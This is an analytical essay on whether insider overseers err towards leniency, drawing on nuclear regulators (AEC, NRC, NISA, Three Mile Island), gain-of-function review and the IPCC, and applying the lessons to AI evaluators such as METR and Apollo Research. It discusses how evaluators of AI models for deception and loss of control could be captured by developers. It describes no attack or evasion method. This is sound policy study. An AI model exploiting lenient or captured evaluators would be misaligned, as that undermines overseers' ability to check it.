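# Insiders as overseers in nuclear power, virology and climate science, and what they suggest about AI evaluators

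## Who the overseers were and how leniency is judged

Oversight of a dangerous technology usually falls to people who already understand it. Few others can read a reactor's safety analysis or judge whether a mutation will help a virus spread, so governments have recruited nuclear regulators from physics and engineering and asked biologists for advice on risky virus experiments. Similarly, a handful of organisations test the advanced AI models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build, and many of the testers belong to the same professional circle as the companies' own safety researchers.

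Critics of insider oversight usually complain that it is too lenient or, in the extreme case, amounts to regulatory capture, where a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. They have said this of nuclear regulators in the United States and Japan and of the reviewers of virus research. Climate scientists are also insiders, because they assess research that they and their colleagues have published, but sceptics spent two decades accusing them of alarmism. *Climate change prediction* (2012), a journal article on that accusation, concludes that when the scientists erred, their estimates were mostly too mild. Even if that is right, the cause it suggests, scientific habits such as restraint and scepticism, has little to do with fondness for an industry. Closeness to a field therefore does not by itself determine which way an overseer errs.

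Part of the difficulty is that overseers in different fields are close to different things. A nuclear engineer is close to the machine that creates the danger, while a climate scientist is close to the study of a danger that other people create. AI evaluators are often close to both the technology that creates the danger and the study of that danger.

### The bodies

Congress set up the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and from 1954 the agency had to promote commercial nuclear power as well as protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that the two jobs were incompatible in a single agency. According to *Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that the jobs should be separated, and the regulatory half of the AEC became the NRC.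 In Japan, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated reactors from 2001 until the reforms that followed the 2011 Fukushima accident. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which was also responsible for the country's energy supply.

In US biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the government on research that could do harm by accident or misuse. A separate federal review, called P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"), examined individual proposals to make potential pandemic pathogens more transmissible or virulent before the government funded the work. These proposals are the disputed part of gain-of-function research, which includes any experiment that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability.

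The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body whose authors assess the published science of climate change for governments. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether the companies building the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research tests models for deception and hidden aims, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. In what follows, a developer is a company that builds advanced AI models, and an AI evaluator is a person or body outside a developer, like the last three, that tests its models or reviews its claims about risk.

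### Insiders and their two commitments

An insider is an overseer who trained in the field overseen, came to the job from it, or is socially close to it. This definition is deliberately loose, and the number of insiders depends heavily on which part of it one applies. *The NRC*, an article by the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, reviewed the official biographies of the first 38 NRC commissioners and found that 16 per cent had worked in the nuclear industry. It cites this figure against the complaint that the agency is too close to the companies it regulates. But 74 per cent had a technical education, 21 per cent had worked for the NRC or its predecessor, and 13 per cent had sat on its reactor safety committee. These groups overlap. At NISA, about 90 of the first 260 staff came from Japan's Science and Technology Agency, which had also served as secretariat to the commission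 directing the country's nuclear development.

Even the number of P3CO reviewers isn't publicly available. Federal auditors complained that "little is known about the composition" of the group, The Hill reported in *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The NSABB, by contrast, publishes its members' names. Its charter, on NIH's page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, allows up to 25 voting members from fields ranging from virology to law enforcement. The roster on that page lists five, including an immunologist, a biomedical engineer and a safety manager at a biotechnology company.

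An overseer's background is at best a clue to what they want. Two commitments matter here. Commitment to the technology is the belief that a field's work is valuable and should go ahead. Commitment to preventing the harm is the belief that a particular danger is grave and that it is one's job to avert it.

One person can support a technology and still oversee it strictly. Edward Teller, the physicist and champion of nuclear energy, chaired the committee that reviewed the AEC's early reactors. The committee required each designer to describe the worst plausible mishap and show that the reactor could prevent or contain it. In the NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, Teller recalls that this requirement made the committee about as popular as a traffic cop.

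Concern for safety can also come from commitment to the technology. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". According to Walker and Wellock, promoters who shared this fear also thought safety indispensable, because one accident could destroy the industry or set it back by years. An official with that motive will agree on many safeguards with one who cares mainly about the people living downwind. They are likely to disagree about an expensive precaution against a very rare disaster, because the industry would certainly have to pay for it, while most of the possible loss would fall on others.

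The words "a particular danger" in the definition also matter, because a virologist may be wholly committed to preventing pandemics and still underrate the laboratory as a source of one. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) observes that experts on each side of the gain-of-function dispute appeal to the public's well-being. Supporters want to learn how a bird flu virus might adapt to people before it does so in nature. Opponents fear that a modified virus will escape from the laboratory or that someone will misuse it.

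METR writes that AI has "potential for both enormous good and enormous harm", and its stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes. That mission commits it to preventing harm, and the danger it singles out is loss of control over AI systems. Recognising that AI could do good doesn't imply believing that development should go ahead, and individual evaluators may differ on whether it should.

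### What an overseer judges

An overseer may have to judge how large a danger is, how well the people being overseen behave and guard against it, and whether to let their work proceed. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a reviewer can think a virus is extremely dangerous, think the laboratory is excellent, and approve the experiment because the expected benefit is large.

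All three appear among the eight criteria in the *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), in which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out the P3CO review. One criterion was whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic. Another was whether the investigator and institution had shown they could work safely and respond to accidents. Others concerned permission: whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the research was ethically justifiable.

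| Body | Size of the danger | Conduct and safeguards | Whether the work may proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, then NRC | Judged it | Judged them | Decided, and could refuse a permit or licence |
| NISA | Judged it | Judged them | Reviewed safety; licensing was in its ministry's charge |
| NSABB | Advises on it | Advises on the rules | Advises only |
| P3CO review group | Judged it | Judged them | Recommended; the funding agency decided |
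| IPCC | Judges it | Outside its task | No say |
| METR, Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | Judge it | Judge them, so far as they have access | No power to refuse |

The power to refuse was usually more complicated than the last column shows. At the AEC, a panel of outside experts reviewed each reactor application separately from the agency's staff, but the commissioners made the final decision and could reject the panel's advice. In Japan, the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, double-checked NISA's reviews. The ministry over NISA was responsible for both licensing reactors and the national energy supply, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*.

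Under P3CO, the agency that wanted to fund an experiment decided whether the proposal fell under the policy and had to go to the review group. The agency also made the final decision after considering the group's recommendation. The group had to recommend against any proposal that failed any of the eight criteria, but it could review only work the department funded. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

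A July 2026 policy has since changed this arrangement. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research and promises an independent third-party review body. The policy also replaces the earlier P3CO policies, according to the law firm Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*.

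AI evaluators have less formal power than any of the nuclear bodies. No developer needs METR's approval to release a model. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to some systems and heavily uses the free computing credits they provide.

Deciding whether to permit something also requires a value judgment that measurement can't supply. The chairman of the AEC's expert panel told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". The charge of alarmism against climate scientists concerns only the size of the danger, because the IPCC doesn't license anything. Critics of nuclear regulators have complained mostly about safeguards and permits. Both accusations could be true, and a single AI evaluator could be too alarmed about what a model can do and too trusting of the company that built it.

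### Lenient or severe compared with what

An overseer is lenient if they judge a danger smaller, a safeguard better or a permission more deserved than a stated baseline supports, and severe if they err in the opposite direction. The baseline may be, for example, a later outcome, another reviewer's opinion or a written standard. If a critic calls an overseer "too soft" without stating a baseline, we learn mainly that the critic would have been stricter.

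Later outcomes are the best baseline when there are enough of them. In climate science, projections of temperature or sea level can eventually be checked against measurements. Nuclear safety has far fewer outcomes to check. Teller said of the early reactors that "the trials had to be on paper", because real errors could be catastrophic. Suppose a regulator puts the chance of a serious accident at one in 10,000 per reactor per year. A fleet of 400 reactors would then average one about every 25 years, so a single accident does not show that the estimate was too low. Twenty-five years without an accident would not show much either, because that would happen 37 per cent of the time if the estimate were right and 14 per cent of the time if the true risk were twice as high.

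Laboratory accidents are presumably more common, but no single repository in the United States collects the reports, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this makes the chance of an escape hard to predict. Some researchers reply that other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data. That is a fair reason to attempt an assessment, but nobody can tell afterwards how lenient it was. AI evaluators can check some forecasts of what models will be able to do, but they cannot check their estimates of the catastrophes that worry them most, just as Teller could not check his for reactor accidents.

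A second opinion is easier to get, but its value depends on who gives it. In 2007 an IAEA review mission commended Japan for updating its nuclear safety framework. The review had a limited scope, as the Atomic Energy Society of Japan later pointed out, and the Japanese government had not applied for the follow-up. The IAEA also exists partly to promote peaceful nuclear energy, so its reviewers may well have shared some of the assumptions they were checking.

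Written standards have the advantage of being set before anyone knows the outcome. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looks for five elements in the oversight of rare but far-reaching accidents: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and enforcement authority. It has applied them to both nuclear safety and high-containment laboratories. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that P3CO did not fully meet them. For example, funding agencies had to refer research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but no standard defined that phrase. This is good evidence that the process was weak, but it cannot show that the reviewers reached a wrong verdict on any particular experiment.

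Leniency is also hard to judge after an accident, because people who know how something ended tend to overrate how foreseeable it was (hindsight bias). The chairman of the commission that Japan's parliament appointed after Fukushima knew the outcome when he wrote that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". One safeguard is to ask which of an inquiry's findings would stand if the accident had never happened. Some findings in the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) would. New guidelines called for structural reinforcement at the plant, but the regulator, NISA, tacitly let the operator delay it, and by March 2011 the operator had done none of the required work on three of the reactors. Anyone with the guidelines and the plant's records could have called that lenient in 2010. The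 claim that the regulators should have expected so large a tsunami needs more care, because it depends on how strong the warnings looked at the time.

Inquiries also bias the record as a whole. A parliament investigates a lax regulator after a reactor melts down, but not an equally lax one that has had no meltdown. Overseers are almost never investigated for severity, because the harm it does lies in plants that nobody built and experiments that nobody ran. ANS argues that overly stringent regulation could make nuclear power uneconomic in the United States, and concedes that no objective measure of a commissioner's performance exists. Antinuclear groups call the NRC too close to the industry, while Congress, through a 2024 law, and the president, through an order, have pressed it to work faster. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find that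 the current reforms have improved efficiency, but warn that further changes could undermine the agency's independence.

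## What theory predicts about committed overseers

Theories of how officials behave give much less reason than one might expect to infer an agency's decisions from its officials' sympathies. In the best-known theory of capture, officials' beliefs hardly matter. Critics still tend to assume that officials who like reactors will license them and that those who fear reactors will not.

### Interests and relationships

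In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it mainly benefits them. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Political parties need votes and resources, which an industry with a lot at stake can offer. Each member of the public loses too little from any one favour to find out about it and fight it.

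Stigler's best evidence comes from the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks and every US state limited truck weights. He found tighter limits where the railways' average haul was short, so that trucks threatened them most, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. These factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also tried to explain when states began licensing barbers, dentists and other occupations, but conceded that those results were not robust.

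Stigler's theory predicts that regulators will be lenient towards firms that can offer political support and strict towards those firms' competitors, as with the strict truck limits that benefited the railways. Officials' convictions play no role in the theory. Stigler thought it useless to preach to commissioners who favoured the railways, because the commission would change only if its political support and rewards changed.

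Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. Later writers applied it to his argument anyway. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018), for example, cites him in describing Japan's nuclear regulator as captured. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket calls overclaiming the article's most notable weakness. That criticism seems fair, because Stigler treats regulation that burdens an industry as an exception his theory can also explain. A theory that covers both helpful and burdensome regulation is testable only if someone measures each side's political strength separately, as he did in his study of trucks.

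Money can also influence officials directly. A regulator who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason not to offend it. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) reports that 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. An agency funded by fees from the firms it oversees has a similar reason. Kwak's worst example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, which seemed to attract fee-paying institutions by promising lax regulation. Both incentives favour leniency because the industry is paying, so donors who fear a technology could push an overseer they fund towards strictness.

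Kwak, a legal scholar, is more interested in officials who have not been bought. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many US bank regulators may have sincerely believed that freer financial markets were good for the public. He explains such beliefs as the result of cultural capture, which works through identity, status and relationships. Officials are more likely to adopt a position if they see its advocates as members of their own group, look up to them, or move in the same social circles.

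The evidence for each mechanism comes mostly from experiments on people who were not regulators. Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random. Players in a bargaining game received better offers when experimenters had labelled them "stars" after a trivia quiz, even though the labels were effectively random. Supermarket cashiers' pace depended on which colleagues could see them, provided their shifts overlapped often. Applying these findings to bank capital rules is a large step, which Kwak supports with anecdotes. In one, a bank executive mistakes an examiner from the bank's usual regulator for a visitor from the new consumer agency, and the examiner replies, "No, I'm one of you."

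Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when the questions are technical, because officials who cannot settle an argument on its merits rely on whether they trust the person making it. It should also be stronger when the industry has high status, many personal ties to regulators, and a social purpose that regulators can share. AI developers and their evaluators seem to meet most of these conditions.

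These pressures favoured the industry in banking, but they need not elsewhere. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment and expect to act on them. To predict which way cultural capture will bias an AI evaluator, we need to know whose good opinion the evaluator values, because the evaluator's friends may include both a developer's safety researchers and people who want the developer to stop.

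Cultural capture is hard to demonstrate. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that the hard part was distinguishing it from "plain old ideology". Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that data on regulators' social lives, such as where their children go to school, are hard to find. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 studies, identified seven descriptions of the idea and ten mechanisms, so researchers have not been measuring a single agreed concept.

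### Officials with a cause

Commitment is central to the economist Anthony Downs's theory of bureaucracy. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), which summarises the argument of his later book, *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), describes five types of official. Climbers and conservers act only in their own interest, while the other three combine self-interest with loyalty to something larger. Statesmen are loyal to society. Advocates are loyal to an organisation or a broad set of policies, and they judge proposals impartially within the organisation but take its side against outsiders. Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy, as Billy Mitchell was to the development of military aircraft.

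A zealot for reactors would presumably license too many, while a zealot for preventing meltdowns would license too few. Either might neglect dangers unrelated to their cause. An advocate's response would depend largely on where the challenge comes from. A virologist loyal to virology might readily reject a colleague's sloppy experiment, and so seem strict to a critic who saw only that decision, but still fight an outside proposal to restrict all experiments of that kind.

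Downs also expected organisations to change with age. Zealots with a new idea often start them, and the organisations then recruit people who already share their goals, since this is easier than converting them later. As they age, their focus shifts from doing their job well to surviving. If he is right, an evaluator founded by people worried about AI catastrophe might at first be strict about that danger, then become more cautious about offending developers because it needs access to their models. Downs states all this as hypotheses, and the 1964 summary contains no tests of them.

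In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, the economist Prendergast (2007) concluded that an agency should want biased staff, and that it sometimes does best with staff who are hostile to the people they deal with. Officials whose pay hardly depends on what they find will investigate carefully only if they care about the result. A heart patient wants surgery only if he needs it, so a doctor who sympathises with him will take care over the diagnosis. But a tax cheat would prefer a careless inspector, so an inspector who sympathised with him would have less reason to look hard.

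The 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* gives the exact condition. Sympathetic officials work harder than hostile ones if

$$\beta_1(1-\rho_1) + \beta_0(1-\rho_0) > 0,$$

where β₁ is what a deserving client gains from approval instead of refusal, and β₀ is what an undeserving client gains from refusal instead of approval. The chance that someone corrects a wrongful refusal is ρ₁, and the chance that someone corrects a wrongful approval is ρ₀. If the sum is negative, hostile officials work harder.

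Consider a company that wants a licence for a risky plant. It wants the licence even if the plant is unsafe, so β₀ is negative, but it wants it somewhat less in that case because an accident would hurt the company too. Say β₁ is 1 and β₀ is −0.8. If mistakes were never corrected, the sum would be 0.2 and the agency would do better with sympathetic staff. But companies appeal against refusals and not approvals, so wrongful refusals are more likely to be corrected. If half of wrongful refusals and a tenth of wrongful approvals are corrected, the sum is 0.5 − 0.72, or −0.22, and the agency should hire sceptics instead.

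In this model, hostile officials investigate harder and make fewer mistakes, whether too lenient or too harsh. Their hostility does not make them severe, because the agency can make them hand over whatever they have found, which prevents them from slanting their recommendations. Someone reviewing a virus experiment or an AI system has far more room to slant a judgement. Hostility in these reviewers could lead to both harder work and unfair refusals, and we cannot tell from the theoretical model which effect would be larger.

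An agency also cannot count on attracting the staff it needs. If applicants can hide their views, the job may attract those who most share the agency's aims and those who most want to frustrate them, while people in the middle stay away. The draft predicts this where people care strongly about the decisions and officials have discretion, as in the oversight of a disputed technology. The same office might therefore employ both enthusiasts and opponents, and its average view would describe neither group.

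### An illustration: one project, four reviewers

This example uses invented numbers to show how commitments, trust and rivals affect a decision. A project has a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 1,000 in the same units. A neutral reviewer approves it if the expected harm is smaller than the benefit, so the chance of harm must be below 1 per cent.

A reviewer strongly committed to the technology might count the benefit double, which raises the threshold to 2 per cent, while one strongly committed to preventing the harm might count the harm double, which lowers it to 0.5 per cent. A reviewer who counts both double has the same 1 per cent threshold as a neutral reviewer, and so will vote the same way.

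Now suppose the true chance of harm is 1.5 per cent. The neutral reviewer should refuse. But if she trusts the applicants and accepts their account of the safeguards, she may estimate the risk at 0.75 per cent and approve, even though her values and threshold haven't changed. Kwak's mechanisms would work this way, by changing which claims an official believes.

The work may also go ahead despite a refusal. If a rival would take over the project with a 1.2 per cent risk, approving the original applicant adds only 0.3 percentage points of risk, and even the reviewer who counts harm double approves.

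| Reviewer | Threshold | Risk correctly read as 1.5% | Risk misread as 0.75% | Rival at 1.2% takes over (added risk 0.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | Refuses | Approves | Approves |
| Counts benefit double | 2% | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Counts harm double | 0.5% | Refuses | Refuses | Approves |
| Counts both double | 1% | Refuses | Approves | Approves |

The last column implicitly assumes that the benefit of 10 is lost if the rival does the work. Approval makes sense only on that assumption, because the rival is the safer of the two. A reviewer might believe this if the benefit were, say, an advantage for her own country. If the rival would deliver the same benefit to the same people, approval would add risk without adding any benefit, and all four reviewers should refuse.

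The argument is stronger when the rival is more dangerous. Some AI companies defend their work by arguing that if others will build powerful AI regardless, it is better to have a careful developer among the leaders. If the rival's project carries a 2 per cent risk and offers equal benefits, approving the 1.5 per cent project lowers the risk by half a percentage point, and the reviewer who counts harm double has the most to gain from saying yes. Prendergast's draft gives a similar case, in which a pacifist has a reason to enlist because whoever took his place would kill more people. The draft adds that this reasoning fails for someone who minds taking part in the killing himself.

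A reviewer who accepts the argument must also believe that refusal would bring in the rival. In the 1.2 per cent case, with the benefit lost on refusal, the reviewer who counts harm double should approve only if she thinks the rival is at least 83 per cent likely to go ahead if she refuses. Approval must also keep the rival out, because if both projects go ahead, approval adds nearly the full 1.5 points. AI companies do not usually stop when a competitor releases a model, so a defender of the careful developer needs another argument, such as that its example will make the others safer. Someone also has to judge which developer is the careful one, and an insider with friends at one of the companies may be too quick to choose that company.

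A reviewer's concern about a danger therefore does not predict her verdict by itself. She may be very worried and still approve a project because she trusts the people running it or fears their competitors more.

### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

An approval alone is compatible with all four theories, but they differ on what else we should find:

- If Stigler is right, an overseer will be hard on newcomers who threaten politically strong firms, and its verdicts will shift when its political support changes, even if the staff stay the same. Beliefs that officials hold because of identity or friendship should change more slowly.
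- If cultural capture is at work, the same evidence will get a kinder reading when it comes from a friend or an admired institution. One could test this by giving reviewers identical files with and without the applicant's name, in the spirit of the studies that have measured bias among grant reviewers.
- A zealot should be severe about one danger and inattentive to others, whoever the applicant is. An advocate should judge colleagues fairly and become partisan when outsiders threaten the field.
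- If Prendergast's account of effort holds, sceptical staff will find more faults and also make fewer wrongful refusals. If they are merely severe, they will make fewer wrongful approvals and more wrongful refusals.
- A reviewer's estimate of the risk, written down separately from the recommendation, would help to separate trust from values. An estimate well below what independent reviewers find suggests misplaced trust. A high estimate followed by approval suggests either that the reviewer puts great weight on the benefit or that she expects a rival to do the work anyway, and one would have to ask her which.

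## Accident inquiries into nuclear regulators

The official inquiries into the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 both concluded that the regulator had been too easy on the industry. Both regulators had taken many of their staff from bodies that promoted nuclear power, but this may not fully explain their leniency, because insiders also gave many of the warnings that these agencies ignored. In the United States, insiders had been giving such warnings since 1956.

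### One agency with two duties

When Congress told the AEC in 1954 to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, the country did not urgently need the electricity. Walker and Wellock attribute the hurry to develop nuclear power mostly to the Cold War, because officials feared the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first and gain prestige from it. Utilities were interested but wary of the costs and the risk of an accident. The AEC preferred private construction, but it needed companies to start building soon because in 1956 Congress had only narrowly rejected a bill that would have made the agency build six pilot plants itself.

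Walker and Wellock write that Atomic Energy Commission officials found it easier to assume that science would solve the remaining safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors. Anyone could see whether a reactor was being built, but a missing safety margin might stay hidden for decades. An official could reason this way without being partial to utilities.

The licensing procedure made it easy to act on such optimism. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and, later, a licence to run it. To get the permit, it had to give "reasonable assurance" that it could run the plant without undue risk to the public, but it could leave some technical questions until construction was under way. AEC officials knew this approach was debatable, but they thought the state of the technology and the commitment to rapid development left them no alternative.

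### The Fermi permit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, later named after Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. Engineers knew much less about breeders than about ordinary water-cooled reactors.

The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported internally that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It also doubted that the company could settle the questions in time for its planned operating licence, and urged the AEC to do more experiments with breeders.

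The public learned of this largely by accident. At a budget hearing in June, Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, was trying to convince a sceptical congressman that private industry was making progress. The AEC was still considering the permit, but Strauss said that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to be there. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the safeguards committee's conclusions. The governor of Michigan asked for a copy of the report, and the AEC refused.

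The AEC's staff were more hopeful, because the company had agreed to run tests that would answer the committee's questions. On 2 August, six days before the planned ceremony, the commissioners voted three to one for a permit, inserting the word "conditional". Commissioner Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do". He explained that they would normally want to be satisfied about safety first, but waiting might delay "a very important program", and he thought the chances of resolving the questions were very good.

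Vance's admission shows that the decision was lenient by the AEC's own ordinary practice, a baseline that does not depend on how the reactor later performed. It is much harder to trace that leniency to the overseers' background or beliefs. The objections came from the safeguards committee's experts, who were recognised authorities on reactor technology. Murray, the only commissioner to vote no, was not a sceptic about nuclear power. In 1953 he had publicly warned that the United States was in a "nuclear power race" with high stakes.

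Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, responded by asking his staff whether a separate body should do the regulating. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead, a 1957 law gave the safeguards committee statutory standing, made its licensing reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill it wanted. The reform left the same insiders in charge but made it harder for the AEC to keep their disagreements private.

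### The core cooling hearings

By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors about four or five times as powerful as any in operation. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat through radioactive decay after shutdown. If a pipe broke in one of these larger reactors and the cooling water escaped, the core could melt and perhaps break through the containment building, which the AEC had treated as the last line of defence. An AEC task force acknowledged this in 1967, after the safeguards committee had pressed the agency to investigate. Public safety now depended heavily on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water after a leak.

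The AEC had done little to find out whether these systems worked. In late 1970 and early 1971 its researchers in Idaho let the water escape through a break from an electrically heated model core, then injected emergency coolant. About 90 per cent of the coolant flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the computer programs that predicted the systems would work. They did not show that the systems in real plants would fail, because the model core was nine inches long, against twelve feet in a power reactor, and the model differed from a real plant in many other ways.

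The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from its overseers in Congress. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria that cooling systems would have to meet. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two years earlier, attacked the criteria as too weak. The AEC eventually agreed to hold national hearings, which began in January 1972, took up 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

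The group's leading critics were outsiders. Henry Kendall was a physicist who admitted he had started out unsure of the basic differences between the two main types of commercial reactor, and Daniel Ford had studied economics. When they visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where the AEC paid scientists to study reactor safety, they were surprised to find the scientists mostly shared their doubts. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a book chapter written soon afterwards, describes how those doubts came out under questioning. It plainly sides with the critics, but it quotes the testimony and internal memos at length.

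Morris Rosen, who headed a branch of the AEC's reactor standards division, had objected before the criteria came out. He and his deputy wrote that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough "to provide a clear basis for licensing". Norman Lauben, a member of the task force behind the criteria, testified that if one variable in the computer programs were 20 per cent lower, cooling systems that met the criteria might not prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said that a 20 per cent difference was within the uncertainty of measurement. The chairman of the task force disagreed with Lauben but conceded that Lauben understood the subject better than he did.

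The most dramatic witness was Philip Rittenhouse, a metallurgist at Oak Ridge. He had studied fuel rods, which began to swell and rupture in the laboratory's tests hundreds of degrees below the peak temperature the criteria allowed. The AEC cancelled the work soon after these results appeared. At the hearings Rittenhouse said that many colleagues shared his concerns and, when challenged, read out 28 names. He had a grievance, and nobody polled the experts to find out how many were content. Rosen thought the doubters were probably a majority of the knowledgeable people available to the regulatory staff.

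Dissent was risky. The AEC had moved Rosen to an advisory post in January 1972, and he later left. Curtis Haire, who managed nuclear safety research for the AEC's contractor in Idaho, testified that the agency inhibited "free and open discussion" of safety in his laboratory's reports. He later lost that position, though officially not as a reprisal. An AEC lawyer accidentally gave Ford a list of hints for witnesses, one of which was never to disagree with established policy.

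Haire and others blamed Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division. Shaw controlled both the development of breeder reactors and safety research on ordinary ones. *Science* magazine reported that between 1965 and 1968 the agency diverted or failed to spend $12 million of its reactor safety money, 8.5 per cent of the total. Walker and Wellock confirm that it moved money from safety projects to breeders. People in the laboratories widely believed that Shaw wanted to be known as the father of the breeder reactor. If they were right, he resembled one of Downs's zealots. Rittenhouse also worked within the AEC's nuclear programme, but he was not responsible for delivering a new reactor.

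In autumn 1972, before the hearings had finished, the AEC told local licensing boards to disregard the cooling question and proceed with 17 new plants. At the end of 1973 it adopted final criteria slightly stricter than the interim ones, as its regulatory staff had recommended, although most reactor manufacturers had asked it to weaken the interim ones. Walker and Wellock call the revisions small but important, while Kendall called them largely cosmetic. The regulators' position was between those of the industry and the critics, but no one had yet run a realistic test to show whether it was right.

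Kendall told the hearing that the problem for the laboratory's experts was "that they are not heard". He did not think outsiders knew more than those experts, but he and Ford could say in public what people whose jobs depended on the AEC would say only reluctantly, if at all.

### Three Mile Island

Congress split the AEC in 1974 and gave the new NRC no duty to promote nuclear power. But the NRC took on the AEC's regulatory staff, who brought with them any habits they had acquired under the old law.

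The first big test came on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, very little radioactivity escaped, and studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

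President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the NRC as well as the plant. The commission reported later in 1979 that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC's practices. It thought the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. One serving NRC commissioner agreed, describing the agency as "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

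The Kemeny Commission supported this judgement with licensing records, testimony to Congress and earlier audits. One of its main complaints was that the NRC could label a problem "generic" because it affected many plants, and then license each plant without solving it. In 1976, for example, the safeguards committee recommended further study of various possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before the second reactor at Three Mile Island began commercial operation. The NRC's staff declared this a generic issue and licensed the reactor two years later with the issue still open.

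The NRC was also reluctant to apply new safety requirements to plants already licensed, a practice called backfitting. Its chairman told a congressional committee that the NRC had not imposed stricter emergency plans on operating plants because it had to balance cost against safety. The committee found that the cost would not have been significant. Even when the NRC caught companies breaking existing rules, it made little use of its power to fine them. Auditors found that it sometimes merged a series of violations into one, took too long to impose penalties, or reduced penalties to spare a company financial hardship.

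The agency's failure to learn from experience may have mattered most. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted the emergency flow of water during an incident, much as operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. An NRC publication described the incident as a "valve malfunction" and did not mention what the operators had done. One NRC inspector saw the danger and spent about five months trying to interest his office in it. He finally went directly to two commissioners, who took him seriously, but they met only a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

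Much of this evidence predates the accident and so does not depend on hindsight. The safeguards committee made its recommendation in 1976, GAO criticised the NRC's neglect of operating data in 1978, and a survey commissioned by the NRC that same year found that most inspectors considered their procedures unclear. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), which reviewed eight investigations of the accident, found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not thought most of them important. Other findings rely more on hindsight. The commission noted that under newer standards the containment building would probably have been sealed sooner, but conceded that the delay had little effect on the small releases that occurred.

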